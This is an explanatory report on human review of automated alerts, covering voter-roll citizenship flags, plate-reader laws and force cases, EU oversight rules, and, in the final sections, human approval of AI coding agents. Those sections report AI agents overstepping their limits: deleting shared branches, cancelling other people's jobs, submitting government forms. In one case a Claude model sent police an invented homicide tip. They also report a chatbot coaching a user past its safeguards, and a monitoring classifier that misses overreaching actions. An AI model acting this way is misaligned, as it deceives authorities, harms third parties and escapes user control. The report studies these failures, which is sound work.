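### SAVE: citizenship flags on voter rolls

In 2025, the government began using the same Social Security records to look for noncitizens among registered voters. Agencies had mostly used SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits, one person at a time. After an executive order in March, the Department of Homeland Security rebuilt it so that states could upload whole voter rolls. According to a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, an official boasted on a recorded call that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

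SAVE first checks the Social Security record. If that doesn't show citizenship, the department searches its other databases, but often can't match the right person. Its naturalisation records are among the most accurate, but officials could not search them without an immigration number that voter rolls don't contain.

By May 2026, states had run about 60 million registrations through SAVE, which identified about 24,000 potential noncitizens, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. How many were really citizens depends on where somebody looked, and how hard:

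| Place | Voters flagged | Since cleared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

In Missouri, the cleared voters are those who dropped off the list after corrections. ProPublica and the Tribune found that more than 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens across 97 Texas counties that had checked in some way. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) describes an examination that puts the share at 22%.

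All the Texas figures are minimums. In Denton County, for example, officials established the status of only 26 of the 84 voters. Twelve were citizens, and 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not, but staff had registered them anyway. Citizens made up 46% of the resolved cases, but because the other 58 were unresolved, the share of citizens among all 84 could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The county removed those who had not provided proof by the deadline, and its elections administrator fears that some were eligible.

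If 22% of SAVE's 24,000 flags were wrong, it misidentified about 5,300 citizens, or one in 11,000 of the voters it checked. Even this low error rate would make about a fifth of the flags wrong, because so few noncitizens are on the rolls. The department's own accuracy figure covers manual reviews. The Washington Times (2026) reports that staff verified records correctly in 98% of these reviews in 2025, down from 99%, and that the department had lowered its target to 97%. The figure doesn't describe the automatic search, which would have produced 1.2 million flags if it had wrongly flagged 2% of 60 million voters.

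### Who was supposed to check

Texas announced in October 2025 that SAVE had found 2,724 potential noncitizens among 18 million voters. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without reviewing them and told clerks to investigate, write to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm, and remove those who didn't reply. Several counties were unsure how to investigate and sent the letters without doing so.

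A better check was available from the state's driving licence agency, which requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a licence. Its files therefore held documents that SAVE had not used. Potter County asked the agency about its nine flagged voters and quickly cleared three of them. The secretary of state's office did not ask the agency or tell the counties to do so.

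In November 2025, Missouri told county officials to make voters flagged by SAVE temporarily unable to vote while the state verified the results. Clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. In Boone County, the second name on the list belonged to a man whom a member of the clerk's staff had registered at his naturalisation ceremony. The St. Louis election board followed its lawyer's advice and refused to change anyone's status. In January 2026, the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error.

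Officials at each level of government assigned responsibility to another level. Brian Broderick, who runs the federal division responsible for SAVE, said his division only supplies a tool and that states must decide whether to keep a voter on the rolls. The Texas secretary of state's spokeswoman replied that the office is not an investigative agency. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said no system is completely accurate. When reporters asked whether barring voters before verification was a problem, he called it a "good point".

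Supporters can reasonably argue that the searches find real errors. Kansas's secretary of state, once sceptical that noncitizen voting was a significant threat, told Congress that SAVE is among the most important tools states have. Lucas (2026), in *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens*, counts at least seven states that identified noncitizens on their voter rolls in the first months of 2026. But officials have not always separated confirmed cases from flags. When a Justice Department official announced that checks had found "several thousand noncitizens", NPR asked whether these were confirmed or only potential noncitizens, and the department declined to comment (*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025).

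NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Court let the government use the rebuilt system again, although a lower court had found that it violated federal privacy protections. The 1988 Act's verification rule offers voters little help, since Congress wrote it mainly for benefit payments. States could still follow its order by searching the registration form and licence files, writing to any voters still in doubt to explain why, and leaving their registration unchanged until they have had a fair chance to answer. The federal government does not wait that long. Broderick has said that when SAVE flags a voter as a noncitizen, Homeland Security also receives a referral for possible criminal investigation, and he mentioned no county check that must come first.

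## What laws and policies require

Los Angeles police officers "shall attempt to verify records obtained prior to conducting an investigative stop". The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General quotes this rule in the review that found 161 correctly read plates on cars that were not stolen. The rule requires only an attempt, so an officer who queries the database, gets no answer and stops the car anyway has complied. It also doesn't specify what officers should compare the records with. The inspector general recommended warning staff that they could face discipline for misusing plate data, but did not recommend changing this wording.

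A usable rule specifies who must check, what they must compare with which evidence, which action must wait for the result, and what happens if nobody checks, but few rules specify all of these.

### California: each department writes its own

California law requires police to publish a policy on plate readers but lets them decide much of its content. In September 2026 the legislature failed for the fifth time to pass a bill regulating Flock cameras, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

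Local rules range from advice to prohibition. Irvine Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)* (2026) tells officers they should verify an alert in the state's police database "if practicable". The City of San Diego (2023) has a better list of checks. Officers should check that the software read the plate correctly and that the issuing state matches the alert, then confirm the plate's status in NCIC, the FBI's database. Checking the state would have exposed the bad match in Aurora. But the San Diego policy states only that officers "should" make these checks "to the fullest extent possible".

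The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) System* requires staff to verify every alert before they detain anyone. Culver City police officers who have only an alert may follow the car but take no other action. Before a stop, a dispatcher or a police computer must confirm that the plate is still wanted, and officers must check the plate by eye.

Culver City waives the confirmation in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies that leave no time for it. The Port of Los Angeles' *Expanded Use Of Automated License Plate Recognition* has the same exception to its rule that officers must confirm stolen-vehicle data with the dispatcher. Some exception is necessary so that officers don't have to wait for confirmation while a kidnapper escapes. But the evidence of an emergency may be the alert itself. The outdated alert for Amber Newell's car in Wisconsin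 described an armed homicide suspect, so officers could have treated it as an emergency. The exception is therefore most likely to apply when a false alert would lead officers to draw their guns.

The Sacramento Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader and Police Observation Devices* forbids stops based solely on a hit and requires independent reasonable suspicion or probable cause. Applied literally, this would prevent officers from stopping a stolen car that a camera had found, unless they treat the confirmed database entry as the independent reason, in which case the rule requires only a database check.

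### State laws that make checking a condition of the stop

At least 28 states have laws that mention plate readers, according to *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026) from State of Surveillance, a privacy site that cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Six of those states passed new laws in 2026. The laws differ most on how long police may keep scans and who may see them. Rules on verifying alerts can be missing. *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers* (2026), from the Missouri Governor's Office, lists minimum standards on deletion, data sales, permitted uses, misuse and face recognition, but none on checking an alert before a stop.

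Under a 2025 section of the Code of Virginia, *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, an alert from a plate reader is not reasonable suspicion by itself. Before stopping a car because of an alert, an officer must either develop independent reasonable suspicion or confirm that the plate "or identifying characteristics" of the vehicle match the database entry that triggered the alert.

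Comparing the whole entry with the car would catch a misread, and in Aurora it would also have shown that the listed vehicle was a Montana motorcycle. The "or" makes it easier for an officer to check only the plate's characters. Neither comparison catches a stale record. Virginia's only protection against stale records is a requirement that the databases update at least every 24 hours, or as soon as practicable, which doesn't help if the listing agency never removed the entry.

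The Virginia State Police (2025) describe confirmation as an "independent comparison" of the alert and the hot-list notification, and encourage officers to verify by radio. The comparison is independent only if the officer uses the photograph in the alert to check for a misread, because the software has already matched its own text to the list.

The Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026), which the governor signed in March, requires an officer without independent suspicion to "immediately confirm visually" that the plate on the vehicle matches the image on the plate reader. The officer must also confirm by other means that the plate number is in one of the databases named in the law.

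Suppose the software misreads 7KLM402 as 7KLM407, which belongs to a stolen car. Comparing the car's plate with the photograph won't reveal the error, because the photograph is of the car the officer is looking at. A database query will reveal it if the officer types 7KLM402 from the car, but if the officer types 7KLM407 from the alert, the database will confirm that 7KLM407 is stolen. The law doesn't specify which number to use. The databases it names include the Department of Licensing's, which covers ordinary cars, so on a literal reading almost any Washington plate would pass. A court would probably require an entry that marks the car as wanted, but the law doesn't state that requirement.

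New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* (2016) has nearly the same wording as Washington's but adds the comparison that Washington left out. Officers must also attempt to verify that the listed plate matches the image, and then query NCIC. The state's code marks this statute for repeal on 1 January 2027. An earlier bill, New Hampshire General Court's *HB675* (2013), as introduced, would instead have treated a match as reasonable suspicion in itself and let officers detain everyone in the car to "confirm or dispel" it, so confirmation would have taken place during the stop.

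The New Jersey Attorney General's *Updated Directive Regulating Use of Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Technology* (2022) requires the officer to learn why the plate is on the list. It warns that officers may have to make a reasonable effort to confirm that the wanted person is in the car before they can lawfully stop it. The directive cites a 1996 state case in which an owner's suspended licence did not justify a stop unless the driver roughly matched the owner's description, such as age and gender. The US Supreme Court set a less demanding standard in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), allowing officers to assume that the owner is driving unless they have information to the contrary. The directive's passage on responding to alerts does not tell officers to compare plates.

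| State | What officers compare | What can follow if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The car's plate or features with the database entry | Prosecutors cannot use the resulting evidence |
| Washington | The car's plate with the image, and the number with a database | Courts exclude the evidence if the violation was knowing, and an injured person can sue |
| New Hampshire | The car's plate with the image, the image with the list, and the number with NCIC | The state can ask a court to ban an agency that repeatedly breaks the law from using readers |
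| New Jersey | In some cases, the driver with the wanted person | Discipline for knowing violations, and the state can suspend an agency's use of readers |

Virginia, Washington and New Hampshire let an officer stop a car without confirming the alert if the officer has a separate reason for suspicion, such as the driver failing to signal. The officer might still draw a gun because of the unchecked belief that the car is stolen.

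Excluding evidence is also a poor remedy for mistaken stops, because innocent drivers usually have nothing a prosecutor would want to use. Officers who searched Denise Green's car in San Francisco, for example, found nothing. Virginia's criminal penalty doesn't help such drivers either, because it punishes misuse of the data, not a skipped check. Washington's right to sue is the only consequence in the table that compensates the person stopped, with damages and possibly lawyers' fees.

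The reporting duties may prove as useful as the conditions. Police in Washington will have to publish how many alerts they received, how many led to stops or arrests, and how many stolen vehicles they recovered. Virginia police must report how many vehicles they stopped because of alerts, and why each vehicle was on a list. Anyone calculating a failure rate has lacked these totals. Neither state requires a count of stops that proved mistaken, though New Hampshire comes close by asking for the number of matches that ended in a release.

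### Chinaryan: how much force a suspected theft justifies

Even a correct plate check does not settle how officers should make the stop. The leading recent decision on that question is the Ninth Circuit's *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), which began with a plate check done by a person, without a plate reader.

In June 2019, somebody stole a black Chevrolet Suburban limousine in Los Angeles. Two days later, Sergeant Fred Cueto saw a similar one less than half a mile from where police had picked up a signal from the stolen car's tracking device. He radioed its plate number, and the dispatcher replied that it belonged to a Dodge Ram, which nobody had reported stolen. Cueto concluded that thieves had put another vehicle's plates on the Suburban. In fact, the state's motor vehicle department had mistakenly sent the owner of the Suburban he saw plates that were one digit off.

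Hasmik Chinaryan was driving home from a Father's Day gathering with her teenage daughter and a friend. Cueto followed her for about ten minutes, during which she broke no traffic laws. About a dozen officers and a helicopter then took part in a high-risk stop. Officers pointed guns at or near Chinaryan, had her lie face down on the road for more than three minutes, and handcuffed all three women. Her daughter was so frightened that she urinated on herself. One officer soon worked out the explanation from the vehicle identification number, but the women stayed in handcuffs for about nine more minutes while a colleague investigated whether thieves had swapped that number too.

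The trial judge dismissed the claims against the individual officers, and a jury then found for the city. In August 2024 the appeal court revived the claims against the officers, holding that reasonable suspicion of vehicle theft alone is not enough to justify such tactics at that stage of a case, unless something about the particular stop calls for them. *Green* had established this in 2014, so the officers could not rely on qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless the law was already clear.

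The officers argued that they had good reason to think they had the right car. The court replied that this mattered only to whether they could investigate, and did not make the people inside more likely to be armed. The judges added that, even if the Suburban had been the stolen one, two days had passed and the occupants might have had nothing to do with the theft. On this reasoning, a confirmed alert justifies a stop but does not by itself justify drawn guns. The officers could have made what the Los Angeles police call a tactical investigatory stop, in which they take cover, keep their guns holstered and order people out to show their waistbands.

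After *Chinaryan*, a jury may still decide that high-risk tactics were reasonable in a stolen-car case. The court refused the women's request to declare the stop unlawful, rejected their proposed jury instructions as misstatements of the law, and upheld the verdict for the city. The decision binds only federal courts in the western states, and officers there still use these tactics often. In August and September 2025, officers used them in 46 of the 68 stops that followed Los Angeles alerts and ended in arrests, according to the Office of the Inspector General. The review has no such figure for stops that ended without an arrest.

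### Herring: an arrest on a cancelled warrant

*Herring v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, concerns an arrest based on an outdated warrant record. In July 2004, an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring had come to collect something from his impounded truck. He had a clerk phone neighbouring Dale County, where another clerk found an arrest warrant listed as active in the computer. The investigator asked for a faxed copy as confirmation, but he and a deputy arrested Herring before it came. They found methamphetamine in his pocket and, in his vehicle, a pistol he could not lawfully have because of an earlier felony conviction.

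The Dale County clerk couldn't find the paper warrant. A court had withdrawn it five months earlier, and nobody had updated the database. She passed on the correction within 10 to 15 minutes, too late to prevent the arrest.

The Court accepted that the arrest was unconstitutional but voted five to four to let prosecutors use the gun and drugs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that excluding it over isolated carelessness with records would deter too little to justify losing the evidence. He wrote that courts could still exclude evidence if police were reckless in maintaining a warrant system or knowingly made false entries. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that police rely heavily on electronic databases and that the threat of losing evidence gives them a reason to keep the records accurate.

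The majority's distinction depends on knowing whether an error is isolated. One wrong entry in a county looks like carelessness, but 15 inaccurate records behind 32 stops in Oak Park, or an officer's remark that outdated alerts are "a constant issue", looks more like a system that nobody maintains. A defendant who wants to argue that errors are systemic needs figures that few departments collect.

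Virginia's exclusion rule is stricter than the one in *Herring* because it doesn't depend on how careless the officer was. But it would not have helped Herring, even if it had applied to warrants found by a phone call. An officer complies by confirming that the car matches the database entry, whether or not the entry is out of date.

### When a person counts as having decided

European rules on automated decisions apply only when a machine makes the decision alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Safeguards still apply in these cases, and under the contract and consent exceptions people can demand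 human intervention and contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work.

Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 just by having an employee press "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. Michigan's fraud examiners would have struggled to meet that standard, since the agency's rules required a fraud finding when a claimant did not reply.

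In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the agency would have decided nothing.

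The judgment shifts attention from whether a person took part in a decision to how much that person influenced it, which is harder to measure. A bank that refuses 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants may be rubber-stamping the scores, or the scores may be accurate. If 20 of those applicants would have repaid, staff caught at most two of the 20 errors. Unless the number of wrong scores is known, the 98 refusals show only that staff usually agreed with the scores.

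Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations stating which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act also allows most solely automated decisions, which the GDPR forbids by default, provided that people can learn about them, object, reach a human and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

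Both versions give organisations a reason to argue that a person was involved in the decision. If that involvement counts as meaningful, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, including the right to have a human look at the case. A weak reviewer can therefore leave the person affected by the decision worse off than no reviewer, unless regulators inspect what the reviewer did.

### The EU AI Act: oversight by design, and two people for a face

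Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections, since telling people to disregard a machine's answer made no difference in the face-matching research that Kokje and colleagues describe.

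Remote biometric identification, which includes police face recognition in public places, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A disagreement prevents action, which it did not do in London's last trial.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for two people to verify a match "separately", which suggests that they should judge independently. But it does not require that the second reviewer be unaware of the first one's answer, and a reviewer who copies the first adds little. Under the Act's preamble, the two may work for different organisations, one may be the operator, and automatic logs can be enough to record their checks. Two people who each glance at the same pair of photographs could comply without using any evidence that the software didn't have.

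Member states can also pass laws exempting police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can lead to an arrest. Even with an exemption from Article 14, separate provisions forbid basing decisions with adverse legal effects solely on the output of police face searches.

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Companies that break the rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies, so a police force may face none.

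### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions made solely by machine, some insist that officials may overrule the software, and others require that human input be meaningful. His argument runs as follows:

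1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. Experiments and field studies suggest that people mostly can't. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often do so in biased ways.
3. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. The promise still makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

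Flock attributes its accuracy partly to "mandatory officer visual verification," and so counts the officer's check as part of its product's performance. In the exchange over SAVE, federal officials called the system a tool and left the consequences to the states.

Ben Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports any human oversight they rely on. The public would then review that justification, and an agency that could not provide it could not adopt the algorithm. Green does not propose keeping the software and removing the people who oversee it.

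The second step is weaker for plate readers than for the risk scores and predictions that much of his evidence concerns. Deciding whether a defendant will reoffend means predicting the future, whereas a dispatcher with a sharp photograph can see whether a character is a 2 or a 7. Even in Michigan, the fraud findings that staff had handled held up better than those the software made alone, though some of the gap may be because staff handled stronger cases.

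Whether a mandate for human review legitimises automated systems depends on what agencies would do without it. Suppose that a system causes 100 wrongful decisions a year in a city, and that reviewers catch half. If the city would have bought the system anyway, the mandate prevents 50 wrongful decisions a year. If the promise of review also persuades two more cities to buy it, the three cities together make 150 wrongful decisions a year, compared with 100 without the mandate. A survey of policies can't show which happens more often, so the legitimising effect is plausible but unmeasured.

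Later writers have mostly tried to fix human oversight. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many reasons besides catching errors. A person may be there to explain a decision, to take responsibility or to treat the people affected with respect. A reviewer who is mediocre at catching errors may still do some of these jobs well. Michelle Davison, who phoned Michigan's agency with her new address, needed someone who would listen and could act. Crootof, Kaminski and Price advise that a law should state which job the person has and give them the means to do it.

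Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), argues that institutions should be built on the assumption that overseers are fallible. He borrows the limits democracies place on officials: duties to give reasons, limited terms, collective decisions and outside review. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out what an effective overseer needs, including the power to change the outcome and access to the relevant facts, both of which Michigan's examiners lacked.

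These replies are compatible with Ben Green's proposal, and plate-reader laws could most easily adopt his demand for evidence. Departments could gather that evidence by planting false alerts. To show with 95% confidence that its staff catch more than 99% of them, a department would need to plant about 300 and have staff catch every one. A force like Roseville's, with two real alerts a day, could not run that test quickly without overwhelming its dispatchers. A state could pool results from many departments that use the same procedure, as long as it reported the results for sharp and blurry photographs separately.

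## Human approval of AI agents' actions

An AI agent can run commands, send messages and change records, and many developers make their agents ask a person before taking some of these steps. A plate reader raises an alert and leaves an officer to decide what to do about it, but an agent also proposes the action, so the person only has to approve or reject it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how well people review such requests by planting dangerous ones among the ordinary ones, much as a police department could plant false alerts.

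### What the approver sees

The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. A user types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry it out. Under the original default settings, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asks for approval before every file edit and command. The user can approve, refuse or click "don't ask again".

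The approver sees the command but has to work out its consequences. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of somebody's work, so a user who doesn't already know which it is has to check.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had reported 93% in March 2026. However, users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

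The gap between the two numbers suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands. A plan comes up once and describes the work as a whole, whereas a long session can include dozens of commands. But neither number measures how well people check, since most of the commands may have been harmless and a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

Many users have stopped looking at commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off. As of June 2026, about half of active users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

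People also check differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study cited in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% to more than 40% as users became more experienced. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. According to the study, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some of the shift may come from people who always wanted the agent to have more independence than the default allowed and took time to change the setting. Watching works well for mistakes the user can undo, but it is too late to interrupt an agent once it has deleted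 a database.

### The planted commands

For its experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, its software for screening requests. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of answers overlapped:

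| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the software. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

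Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the two figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic designed the study and used it to justify a change to its product. The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own code, so ordinary users may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even at three times that rate, they would miss more than half. This is far worse than the face-matching results, probably because dangerous commands were rare and the testers had no reason to expect one.

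### Software that screens the requests

Anthropic has mainly responded by asking people for approval less often. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this mode checks an AI agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier first makes a quick pass that errs towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at greater length before deciding.

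Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Longer reasoning removed most of the needless blocks but let more of the dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

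After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The user then sees a few doubtful requests instead of hundreds of routine ones, which gives them more reason to look closely. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often,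 harm could be equally common in both modes overall.

Careful human review may still be useful. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Results from testers answering their fiftieth prompt may not apply to an engineer who approves one such change a week.

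### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. In the tip, the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

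No person approved the false tip that an Anthropic model submitted about an unsolved Philadelphia murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out, according to the company's explanation, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not forbid submitting forms.

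A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of. Auto mode's classifier instead treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it would probably have stopped the tip. A person who read the form could also have easily rejected it, since software can't remember seeing someone in a street. But a person who had been approving form after form on random websites might not have read this one.

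An instruction to stop is also weaker than software that holds the form until somebody releases it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate case in which a Claude model submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before submission.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. That prevented any harm, but officials have not explained why the site marked the tip as spam, so the filtering is hard to count as a check. A filter that discards an invented tip for the wrong reason could also discard a real one.

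If the tip had reached a detective, the detective could not have told from its wording that a machine wrote it. The patrol officers in Baltimore County had the same problem with the school's report of a gun. Trying to find the witness would have been the right check, but it would have taken time during a murder investigation to look for someone who did not exist.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was made. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

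### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that nobody passed on

AI companies also receive alerts about their own users. When a company flags an account for violent conversations, its staff have to decide whether to call the police. A mistaken call can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, but failing to report a real threat can be far worse.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, reports that OpenAI had first flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not alert the police.

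The province sued in September. It alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Altman and other leaders overruled them. This claim comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it. The suit seeks damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that Altman had apologised publicly but, according to the suit, the promised reforms never came.

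A company's reviewer can do only part of the three checks alone. The reviewer can read the conversation and the messages around it to judge whether it looks like fiction, anger or a plan. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), a journalist who revealed some of the shooter's conversations learned that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. A reviewer who saw someone trying to do that would have more reason to worry. But a conversation from June is poor evidence of what somebody intends in February, and the text can't show who was typing or whether they had a gun, while the police can find out.

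That is a good reason to refer cases on less evidence than an arrest requires, provided the police treat the referral as a lead. But referring cases this way also produces many mistaken referrals. For example, suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a year and ten belong to people who will attack someone.

| Review policy | Dangerous accounts referred | Harmless accounts referred | Share of referrals that are right | Attackers not referred |
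|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer 90% of dangerous and 5% of harmless accounts | 9 | 500 | 2% | 1 |
| Refer 50% of dangerous and 0.5% of harmless accounts | 5 | 50 | 9% | 5 |

The stricter policy produces a smaller share of false alerts and would be easier to defend to users and the police, but it leaves four more attackers unreported. So a company that judges its reviewers mainly by how few harmless people they report encourages them to miss attackers, which is the most serious mistake.

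The Tumbler Ridge case can't show how often reviewers get this wrong, because flagged accounts whose owners did no harm rarely become public. If the whistleblowers are right, the safety team made the better judgement but lost the argument. The case would then resemble Brandon Mayfield's, in which the FBI dismissed a correct conclusion from the Spanish police.

A company could reduce that risk by requiring anyone who overrules a recommendation to record the reason and set a date for reviewing the account again. It should also avoid requiring senior approval only for calling the police, because that would make one answer easier to give than the other, like the manager rule that consultants proposed in Michigan.

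### The three checks on an agent's request

An agent's request to act can be wrong in the same ways as a plate-reader alert. Anthropic gives examples of a misreading and a wrong target from its own staff's work. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code), and it tried to delete the shared copies, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Information can also go out of date while an agent works. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, auto mode now gives its classifier the current state of the project, which amounts to a record check.

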